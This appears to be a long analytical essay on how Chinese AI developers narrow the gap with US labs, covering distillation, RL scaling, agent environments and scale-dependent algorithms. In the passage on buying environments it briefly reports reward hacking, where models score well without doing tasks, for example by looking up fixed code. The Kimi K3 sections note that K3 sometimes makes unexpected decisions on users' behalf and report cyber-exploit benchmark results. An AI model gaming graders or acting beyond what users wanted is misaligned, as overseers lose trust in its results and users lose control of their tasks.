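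China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) had interpreted an earlier White House memo on distillation as an attempt to keep the competitive order aligned with American interests.

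In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told US officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but they made no firm commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. Distillation isn't illegal, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself. The objection is to using fraudulent accounts and breaking terms of service, which at both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of model output to build competitors.

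The Reuters documents show that training on a rival's outputs has become ordinary. In November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with GPT-4o mini and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. American developers also distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

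### How much of the progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert is the best-known sceptic of Washington's view. Assuming that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He says this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set was 20 billion tokens. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

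He may be a little too dismissive about DeepSeek. By his own assumption, its exchanges would contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, and about 4 billion tokens from R1 were enough to turn Qwen models into decent reasoners. But the same amount of data would have added much less for DeepSeek, because by 2026 it already had strong reasoning models of its own, and it used some of the exchanges for grading and for rewording politically sensitive answers.

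Lambert's more important argument is that another model's answers can't replace the RL that follows fine-tuning, because RL trains a model on answers it has just written itself. Generating those answers takes most of the compute used in RL, and the follower has to supply it. Distillation can give the follower's model a better starting point in an unfamiliar field, which is where Lambert thinks it helps most. But as developers spend more on RL, the earlier fine-tuning contributes a smaller share of the final performance.

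When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that distillation from closed American models had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". He credited Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and architecture instead. Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, similarly pointed to versions of attention that need less compute.

The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That doesn't follow, because a developer would collect millions of answers even for a modest improvement if the answers were cheap enough. Yet Lambert has no measurement of what Moonshot or MiniMax gained either, and a several-fold saving of the kind Epoch AI estimates would matter a great deal to a company short of chips. The evidence fits the view that distillation substantially helped developers who could already train strong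 models, but it doesn't support the idea that most of their progress came from it.

### What a teacher can't pass on

A student model's size is one limit on what it can learn. A 1.5-billion-parameter model lacked the capacity to use all 4 billion tokens of R1's output. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. It also warns that distilled models may look better on popular benchmarks than they are in general use.

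A stronger teacher doesn't always help. Lambert reports that the open projects Olmo and OpenThoughts both had a very hard time updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked better. Sometimes the teacher's data makes the student worse. A follower that gets the leader's best model still has to do research to use it.

Distillation also requires access to the model, so a follower can't distill one that its developer keeps for internal use or offers only to other chosen customers. Lambert says that frontier developers already use internal-only models to generate training data. Withholding a model completely would protect it from this kind of copying, but the developer would lose the revenue from selling it. Lambert doubts that any leading company will give up its API soon.

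Short of that, companies can verify their customers more strictly or look for thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the replies to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as such defences improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But cutting off access mainly stops the follower from getting the next model's outputs, since the student model keeps what it has already learned.

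### Kimi K3 and the refusal hypothesis

If a teacher model refuses to answer questions on a subject, it gives the student model no examples of that subject to learn from. Kimi K3 may have been an example of this. It scored close to the best American models on many general benchmarks but was far worse at hacking.

The British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Kimi K3 with the most capable American models in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the most capable American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American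 models reached 28.5.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation as an explanation for the gap. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model at the time. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so data collected from Claude would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little hacking. The institutes had tested the American models with these safeguards turned off, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have accessed through the public product.

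The explanation is plausible, but so is the simpler one that Moonshot put little effort into training K3 to hack, which would have produced the same result even if it had never used Claude. The Decoder also reported that K3 lagged far behind in mathematics, which a teacher's refusals wouldn't explain. The US agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect, given the long RL stage that follows fine-tuning.

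Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the hypothesis. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the released version's training, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. These scores aren't comparable with ExploitBench's, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models.

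Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Moonshot used substantially more RL compute, trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task together, and reworked its training system so that extra compute gave steady returns. K3's base model was therefore not what had held it back.

The deliberate cuts also roughly test whether K3 was weak mainly because it had seen too few examples of hacking. If it was, removing such examples from K3.1 Pro's training should have undone most of the improvement, but it took away only 9.5 points out of a gain of 57. The test isn't conclusive, because the filter may have missed some relevant material and Moonshot could have found a more permissive teacher in the meantime. Still, most of the improvement probably came from better general skill at programming and at long, multi-step tasks.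 Claude's refusals may have contributed to K3's weakness, but Moonshot overcame it within three months by using more of its own compute for RL.

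## Large-scale reinforcement learning and private data

The kind of RL that Moonshot relies on took little compute when DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, only 3.75% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. Developers have since used much more. RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). A follower that copied the first reasoning models with little compute may not have enough to copy the later ones.

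### Why the cost rises

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once. In RL, the model has to write each attempt one token at a time before a grader can score it. Attempts get longer as tasks do. An agent fixing a bug in a large program may read dozens of files, run the tests, change something and run them again, and the grader can't score the attempt until the agent finishes.

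Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates what this costs. If an attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, it costs $7.50, about 200 times as much as one of R1-Zero's answers. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs costs $2,400. Mechanize builds RL tasks for a living and has an interest in making cheap ones look wasteful. It also took the group size of 64 from R1, but DeepSeek used 16 for R1, which would cut the cost per run to $120. The $15 is also close to a retail price, and a developer running its own model pays less. But even a tenth of Mechanize's figure would be far above what a mathematics problem cost in 2025.

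Failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. At a success rate of 2%, a developer pays for an average of 50 attempts per success, which costs $375 at Mechanize's prices. About a quarter of groups of 64 attempts would contain no successes at that rate, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal.

A 500,000-token attempt may also receive only one score, like a 10,000-token answer, so the developer gets a fiftieth as much feedback per token. GRPO applies that score to every token, so it can't distinguish the one command that ruined an attempt from hours of sensible work.

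### S-shaped returns

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, studied what developers gain from using more compute for RL. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. Individual experiments took up to 16,000 chip-hours, except for the largest run, which took 100,000. That run took about as many chip-hours as R1-Zero, but it used newer chips and a far smaller model.

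They trained on a collection of about 53,000 problems, but held back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model answered each test problem 16 times, and the team plotted its average success rate against compute. The points followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the success rate after C chip-hours and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

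Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 chip-hours and a B of 2. It reaches 40% after 10,000 chip-hours, 52% after 20,000, 57.6% after 40,000 and 59.4% after 80,000. The last doubling uses 40,000 more chip-hours and adds less than two percentage points.

The curve can also predict results. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their largest run, it closely predicted the second half. Developers can therefore abandon a poor recipe early, which helps most when they can't afford many full runs.

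Some changes raised the ceiling. The software that writes the answers and the software that updates the model round numbers slightly differently, which disrupts training. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer to reduce this mismatch raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO's update formula with CISPO, which MiniMax had published, also raised it by a large margin. Longer answers and larger batches raised it too, although both slowed progress at first. Model size also mattered. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

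Other choices mainly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling, including how the loss was averaged, how the advantages were scaled, how the problems were ordered, and how much answer generation overlapped with model updates. For example, keeping the chips that generate answers busy during updates let the model reach nearly the same ceiling sooner.

The distinction is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Dropping problems that the model already solved 90% of the time raised the fitted ceiling when the team tested that change alone, though the summary says the choice of problems mostly affects speed. When the team removed one ingredient at a time from its finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, even without CISPO, apparently because the remaining ingredients compensated.

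A follower who has read the paper can copy the precision fix and the CISPO formula at almost no cost. But longer answers, larger batches and a larger model all take compute, however well the follower understands why they work.

All these results come from single questions with checkable answers, nearly all in mathematics, and the team left agents to future work. Each ceiling is also specific to a model and a set of problems. The extra compute in these experiments went to repeating the same problems, so a developer that has reached its ceiling may still make progress with new tasks.

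### How much of training is now RL

No leading developer appears to have published the share of its training compute that went to RL in 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, wrote in 2025 that spending on RL was generally still small compared with pretraining. If a developer started from R1-Zero's 3.75% and increased RL compute tenfold without enlarging the base model, RL would use 37.5% as much compute as pretraining. After another tenfold increase, it would use nearly four times as much as pretraining. This calculation applies OpenAI's growth to DeepSeek's starting point, and base models have grown too.

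Epoch AI thinks there is little public data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3. If so, a follower starting now would need less compute than those models did to get the same result. RL compute has clearly grown beyond the few per cent of pretraining compute used for R1-Zero, but no published accounts support the frequent claim that it now rivals pretraining.

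### How Moonshot trained Kimi K3 as an agent

Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 gives one of the fullest public descriptions of agent training. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, after fine-tuning, Moonshot used RL to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding work) and three levels of reasoning effort. To control effort, Moonshot set a token budget for each problem and gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded it. It started training with the largest budget and lowered it step by step to produce the lower-effort models.

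Moonshot then merged the nine models into one by distillation. The student model writes its own attempt at a task, and the teacher for that field and effort level scores every token. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the teacher would have given it 40%, the reward is about +0.69. If the teacher would have given it only 5%, the reward is about −1.39. The procedure limits extreme rewards so that a single token can't dominate.

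The student therefore learns from every token rather than from one score at the end, which saves a lot of compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 team reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME this way in 1,800 chip-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL, according to figures that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Moonshot had to train nine teachers, and couldn't have used a closed American model instead because the method requires the teacher's probabilities.

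The recipe is easy to copy on a small scale. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter software agent made by merging three experts. Its developers used 64 chips to train each expert with RL and 128 for the merger, because the three experts, which served as teachers, and a reference model had to run alongside the student.

Agents also need sandboxes, isolated computers where they can run commands and break things without harming anything outside. Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes for training and evaluation combined, from about 1.5 million images, which are saved starting states with the necessary files and programs installed. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives the same total in round numbers. Moonshot first tried containers, which share the host machine's operating system, but aggressive agents crashed or froze the host. It switched to small virtual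 machines that it could pause in 133 milliseconds and resume in 49. Pausing matters because a sandbox can spend about 98% of its life waiting for the model's next command.

K3's total of 51 million sandboxes is less prohibitive than it sounds, because sandboxes are cheap compared with AI chips. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that DeepSeek uses. One unit has about 160 ordinary servers and provides about 3 million sandboxes a day, so it could supply K3's total in roughly 17 days. Since most sandboxes are idle at any moment, a single server can hold up to 800 small virtual machines or 3,200 containers. The number of sandboxes can also exceed the number of attempts by the model. In a small test run on 16 chips, *Sandman* (2026) used 1,281 sandboxes for 640 graded attempts, because each attempt was graded in a separate sandbox.

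A follower doesn't have to write the sandbox software either. kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, the system that ran K3's agent training, is public, though it doesn't include the RL code. Building such a platform from scratch is hard. DeepSeek's has to start as many as 32,000 sandboxes for one job, keep their contents when another job takes the training chips, and stop agents from cheating or damaging the machines.

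Generating the attempts is still the main expense, but a well-funded company can afford it. Moonshot ran its experiments with million-token contexts on no more than a few hundred chips. Others can start from K3's published weights. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe training a coding agent from K3 at their company, Applied Compute. In 50 steps, which took less than a day, the agent matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach. They sell this kind of training and report only one task, but the result agrees with Khatri and colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster.

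### Buying environments and expertise

Moonshot didn't publish K3's datasets, and the most important data for an agent are RL environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers, describe an environment as the actions a model can take together with everything those actions affect. A task adds an instruction and a grader. For example, the environment might imitate Excel. The instruction could be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution.

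More than 35 start-ups sell environments, according to SemiAnalysis, and so do older firms such as Surge and Mercor that used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Barber and Denain collected most of these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Task with a grader | $200–2,000 |
| Unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
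| Contract with a supplier | often $100,000s to millions per quarter |

SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas to train its ChatGPT agent. At the usual price, these would have cost several million dollars. A follower can buy many of the same products, because suppliers often sell to several customers. Leaders can keep some environments private by buying exclusive rights, which cost four or five times as much, but they can't stop another supplier from building a similar environment, such as a replica of Excel.

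The total cost can still be large. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for 500,000 tasks. But Barber and Denain cite roughly $19 billion as OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2026, so a follower that can afford the compute can probably afford the tasks.

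Quality is harder to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. One common trick in programming tasks is to look up the later version of the code that contains the fix. Moonshot's graders penalise several such tricks, and give no credit for a website that fails to build or only appears to work. Closing the loopholes takes many rounds of testing against a capable model. One researcher complained that most people produce buggy, machine-written website copies that are useless for training.

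Tasks also become less useful as a model improves. Developers want tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and may discard them once the rate reaches about 70%, so a leader has to keep buying harder ones. A follower with a weaker model may learn little from the leader's newest tasks even if it obtains them, but could still learn from those that have become too easy for the leader's model.

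Experts write many of the tasks, and sometimes full solutions for the model to imitate. Solutions are useful where nobody can build a reliable grader. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers tend to buy solutions because fine-tuning on a good one is much easier than running RL at scale. Suppliers said that finding experts was less difficult than supervising them, checking their work and making sure they weren't getting a language model to do it. Trailing developers can hire from the same pool of experts, or use a stronger model's answers where they can get them.

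### Making tasks automatically

For *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot had already built a large pipeline to generate synthetic agent data and run RL in a mixture of real and synthetic environments. K3's 1.5 million images suggest that it went much further with K3. An image isn't exactly a task, but at even $200 each, the images would have cost $300 million. Moonshot must have produced most of them automatically, perhaps from public code, where one repository can yield many bugs to fix and the tests already exist.

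Synthesising tasks works best where a program can check the result. A synthetic task in law or medicine still needs someone who knows the right answer, and a model that writes both the question and the grading rules may make the same mistakes in both. Synthesis also favours developers that already have a strong model to write and test the tasks.

### Licensed material and logs of real use

Little is publicly known about what developers pay for licensed material. Some of the most useful deals may give developers access to a product and the people who understand it, rather than to text. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help create environments or tasks, though the terms aren't known. A follower without a partner can build a replica of the product,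 but will miss unusual cases that the product's own engineers have seen. Some companies refuse to cooperate. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping tool.

A popular service can collect logs of real use for almost nothing, and a rival can't easily buy them. The logs record what people ask for, where the model goes wrong and how users correct it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks without training the largest models. Moonshot AI bases internal tests on problems that recur in its users' work with agents. So a follower needs enough users of the right sort, though not necessarily as many as OpenAI has.

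K3's weaknesses may partly reflect too few conversations with demanding customers. Moonshot acknowledged a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and the best American models, despite similar scores on many tests. It also warned that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf, though it blamed that problem on its emphasis on long, difficult tasks.

### How far open data goes

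Private data gives no great advantage in mathematics. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO were released with their training problems, and Khatri and colleagues ran their 100,000-hour experiment on a dataset from other researchers. Similar resources are starting to appear for agent training. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* provides a common format for building and sharing environments. The start-up Prime Intellect runs a public hub for them and offers training software, as the company's Johannes Hagemann explained in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. Both free and commercial environments vary in quality.

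*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-source model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The model ranked first or second among models with published weights on most tests of coding and agent work, and it beat both versions of GPT-5.6 in the comparison on a test of banking tasks. These scores suggest that agent skills don't depend on the logs and contracts of the largest companies, though they don't show how much of the training data was public.

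K2-Horizon did much worse on expert-level science. K3 has a similar weakness. It scored 43.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 53.3% for Claude Fable 5, though it was only a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Better tasks from working scientists might close such gaps. Moonshot argued in the K3 report that open developers had kept improving post-training on base models of about a trillion parameters, and that their models would converge while the best closed models pulled ahead. So it trained a base model nearly three times that size.

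## Algorithms whose benefit grows with compute

Moonshot's larger base model took more compute to train, but it may also have benefited more from published methods. Some algorithms save a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones. When a developer publishes such an algorithm, every rival can use it, and those with the most compute gain the most. The most important example is the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

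### The gain as a function of compute

People usually quote a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, such as 5, which is enough only if it is the same for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C / f(C).

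They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. Part of the loss never goes away, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest typically falls as a power of compute. Suppose this remaining loss is C^−a under the old method and C^−b under the new one, with b larger than a. The new method matches the old one when it uses an amount of compute C′ such that:

C′^−b = C^−a, which gives C′ = C^(a/b)

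The gain is therefore:

f(C) = C / C′ = C^(1 − a/b)

In practice the two curves also have different coefficients, which multiply the gain by a fixed factor. If a equals b, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale.

If a = 0.06 and b = 0.09, the exponent is one third, and a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. A new method that uses 4 times less compute than an old-method run of 10^18 FLOP would use 40 times less at 10^21 and 400 times less at 10^24.

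Suppose a leader has ten times the follower's training compute and both switch to the new method on the day it comes out. Under the old method, the leader's remaining loss was 13% lower than the follower's, because 10^−0.06 is about 0.87. Under the new method, it is 19% lower. Both models improve, but the leader's improves more. The follower still needs ten times as much compute to catch up using the new method. Under the old method, a 19% reduction in remaining loss would have taken 10^(b/a), or about 32, times as much compute.

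### The Transformer and the LSTM

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary. A Transformer relates all the tokens in a passage to one another directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at a range of sizes on the same web text. In the curves they fitted to the results, the remaining loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer.

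The paper puts the Transformer's gain over the LSTM at 7.9 for runs of about 10^15 FLOP and 29 for runs of about 10^17 FLOP, and extrapolates a gain of 77 beyond the range of its experiments. These figures come from a November 2026 revision, so earlier commentary quotes somewhat different ones.

Translation systems from 2017 provide a rough check on the extrapolated gain of 77. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that the smaller of the two original Transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train and matched or beat an English-to-French system that took 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of about 23. The larger one took 2.3 × 10^19 and did about as well as a group of older models that took 1.2 × 10^21, a gain of about 52. The comparison systems weren't the same LSTM and the task was different, but gains of this size make 77 believable.

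The other large scale-dependent gain in the study came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate.

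By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with 10^24 FLOP would train a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters on 140 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, or one of 41 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. Switching to the Chinchilla rule brings almost no gain at 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP, a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22, and about an 18-fold gain at 10^24. This is probably the clearest case of a free method that favours developers with more compute. A rival can adopt the rule by changing its planned model size and number of training tokens, but with only 10^20 FLOP it would gain almost nothing.

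### How much past progress depended on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain that gain but could account for very little of it at small scale. Their own experiments showed a 7.9-fold gain. They multiplied this by rough figures from other research (2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens) to get a gain of about 76-fold.

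By contrast, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for 2023 in their analysis, moving from the LSTM to the early Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold, and the later refinements they tested 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is in proportion to their logarithms. On that basis, the Transformer accounts for 72% and the Chinchilla rule for 16%, so the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

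The 88% figure is extrapolated a very long way from small experiments. The Transformers tested had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia V100 chips. At 40 tokens per parameter, training the largest took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is some 65,000 times larger, and frontier training runs have since come to use far more compute than that.

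Small errors in the exponents therefore greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponents without fixing the curves at any measured point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to tune Transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the difference. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the figure of 3,360 is too uncertain to rely on.

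A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objects that the study tested six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, and lists untested methods used in DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Kimi K2. This is a fair criticism of the 88% figure, because many small, untested gains would reduce the Transformer's share. Gundlach and colleagues concede that such gains may explain part of the 6.5-fold difference between their total and Ho's. But the omitted methods include newer kinds of mixture-of-experts, whose benefit may grow with compute, so testing them wouldn't necessarily make scale look less important.

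Gains that grow with scale also make it hard to say how quickly algorithms are improving, because the answer depends on the baseline. If a developer trains a larger Transformer every year without changing the algorithm, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, as calculated by Gundlach and colleagues, but not at all relative to the previous year's Transformer. A follower stuck at a fixed amount of compute would see none of this apparent progress, even if it knew everything the leader knows.

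### Methods that help small and large developers alike

Many ordinary refinements to the Transformer seem to help at every scale. They include normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range), position encodings (which mark where each token is in a passage) and optimisers (which set how much each parameter changes during training).

Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual components with ablations, replacing one component of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with an older one and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Normalising before each layer's computation instead of after it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent, and rotary position encodings reduced it by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original kind.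 A newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The schedule for lowering the learning rate during training made less than 5% difference.

These figures can't simply be multiplied. Multiplying them would give a 3.55-fold loss of compute efficiency from restoring the older versions of four components (normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule), but restoring all four together caused only a 1.33-fold loss. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that a single old part fits badly into a modern design, so that each ablation exaggerates the contribution of the newer part it replaces.

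The loss of this older-style Transformer fell with an exponent of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern one. That difference would only about double the gain from the refinements over a ten-million-fold increase in compute. The difference in exponent between the LSTM and the modern Transformer would multiply the gain by about 90. Changing the optimiser also had little effect on the exponent. So when someone publishes a better normalisation method, the leader and the follower save a similar share of their compute, and the compute gap stays about the same.

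*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by a team at the University of Chicago, similarly separates "compute-independent" advances, which help at every scale, from "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at high compute. It places normalisation and rotary encodings in the first group, and the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention in the second. Sparse attention links each token to only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention shares some stored data across the parts of the attention mechanism.

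The team tested several of these methods on two small models, training each for 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps a model needed without the method divided by the number it needed with the method to reach the same loss, so a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
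| Multi-query attention | 0.673 | 0.931 |
| Sparse attention | 0.515 | 0.964 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.836 | 1.421 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.870 | 1.350 |
| FlashAttention | 1.063 | 1.000 |
| Last three combined | 3.483 | 1.800 |

The team reads the first two rows as support for its classification, since both methods hurt the smaller model and did roughly no harm to the larger one. But multi-query attention is meant to reduce the memory a model needs while writing an answer, not to lower training loss. In the original 2019 experiments, it cut the time to produce a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 and left training speed almost unchanged. The Chicago team measured only training, so its experiment can't show whether the method's intended benefit grows with scale. An engineer could also predict much of that benefit by calculating how much memory a larger model will need.

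The sparse attention result has a different problem, because its reported gain contradicts its loss. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a loss of 3.418, clearly better than the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, a method that beats the baseline's final loss within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1, but the table gives 0.964. Multi-query attention also beat the baseline, with a loss of 3.535, and its reported gain is also below 1. There must be an error in the calculation or the reporting, so both rows are weak evidence.

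The lower half of the table is more useful, because it confirms that normalisation and rotary encodings help in both models, though not that their gains stay constant. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, but two sizes and a fixed number of steps are too little evidence to establish a trend. Josephson (2025), one of the team, acknowledges in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the models were small and that the classifications rest partly on the literature rather than on tests at many scales.

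Measuring compute in FLOP does not capture some gains in training speed. FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data during attention but barely changes the amount of arithmetic, so its gain in FLOP is about 1x. It still cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

### The dispute over mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) design saves training compute compared with a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Estimates of the saving range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20 or more, and researchers have disagreed about whether it grows or shrinks as models get larger.

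*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022) found that adding experts improved every model it tested, but by less as the models grew. It still predicted some benefit for base models of more than 900 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments and concluded that the benefit instead increases as models grow. They point out that the 2022 study trained all its models on the same 130 billion tokens. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model needs longer training than a dense one before its advantage shows, so with a fixed amount of text the largest MoE models were the most undertrained.

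Krajewski and colleagues increased the amount of training text along with model size and found that the compute saving grew too. Making each expert smaller and using more of them at a time helped further. They estimate a 20-fold saving for an MoE run of 10^20 FLOP and a more than 40-fold saving above 10^25 FLOP. The second figure is a projection far beyond any model they trained, since their largest had 3.7 billion parameters in total.

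In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) also find that the gain grows with compute, but their estimate is smaller. They trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group, choosing the learning rate and batch size separately for each level of compute. For an MoE model that activates about 3% of its experts, they predicted a gain of just over 7x at 10^22 FLOP.

They then tested the prediction with a run of roughly that size. They trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and the MoE model scored slightly higher on average across a large set of benchmarks, 45.5 to 44.0. Because both models trained on the same data, the compute saving is the ratio of their active parameters, about 7. However, the MoE model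 did worse on one collection of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7 to the dense model's 48.0.

Tian and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Krajewski's team partly to the earlier team's use of the same training settings throughout, and partly to its design, which activated an even smaller share of the experts. The figure of 7 has better support because Tian and colleagues checked it in a much larger run than those behind the figure of 20.

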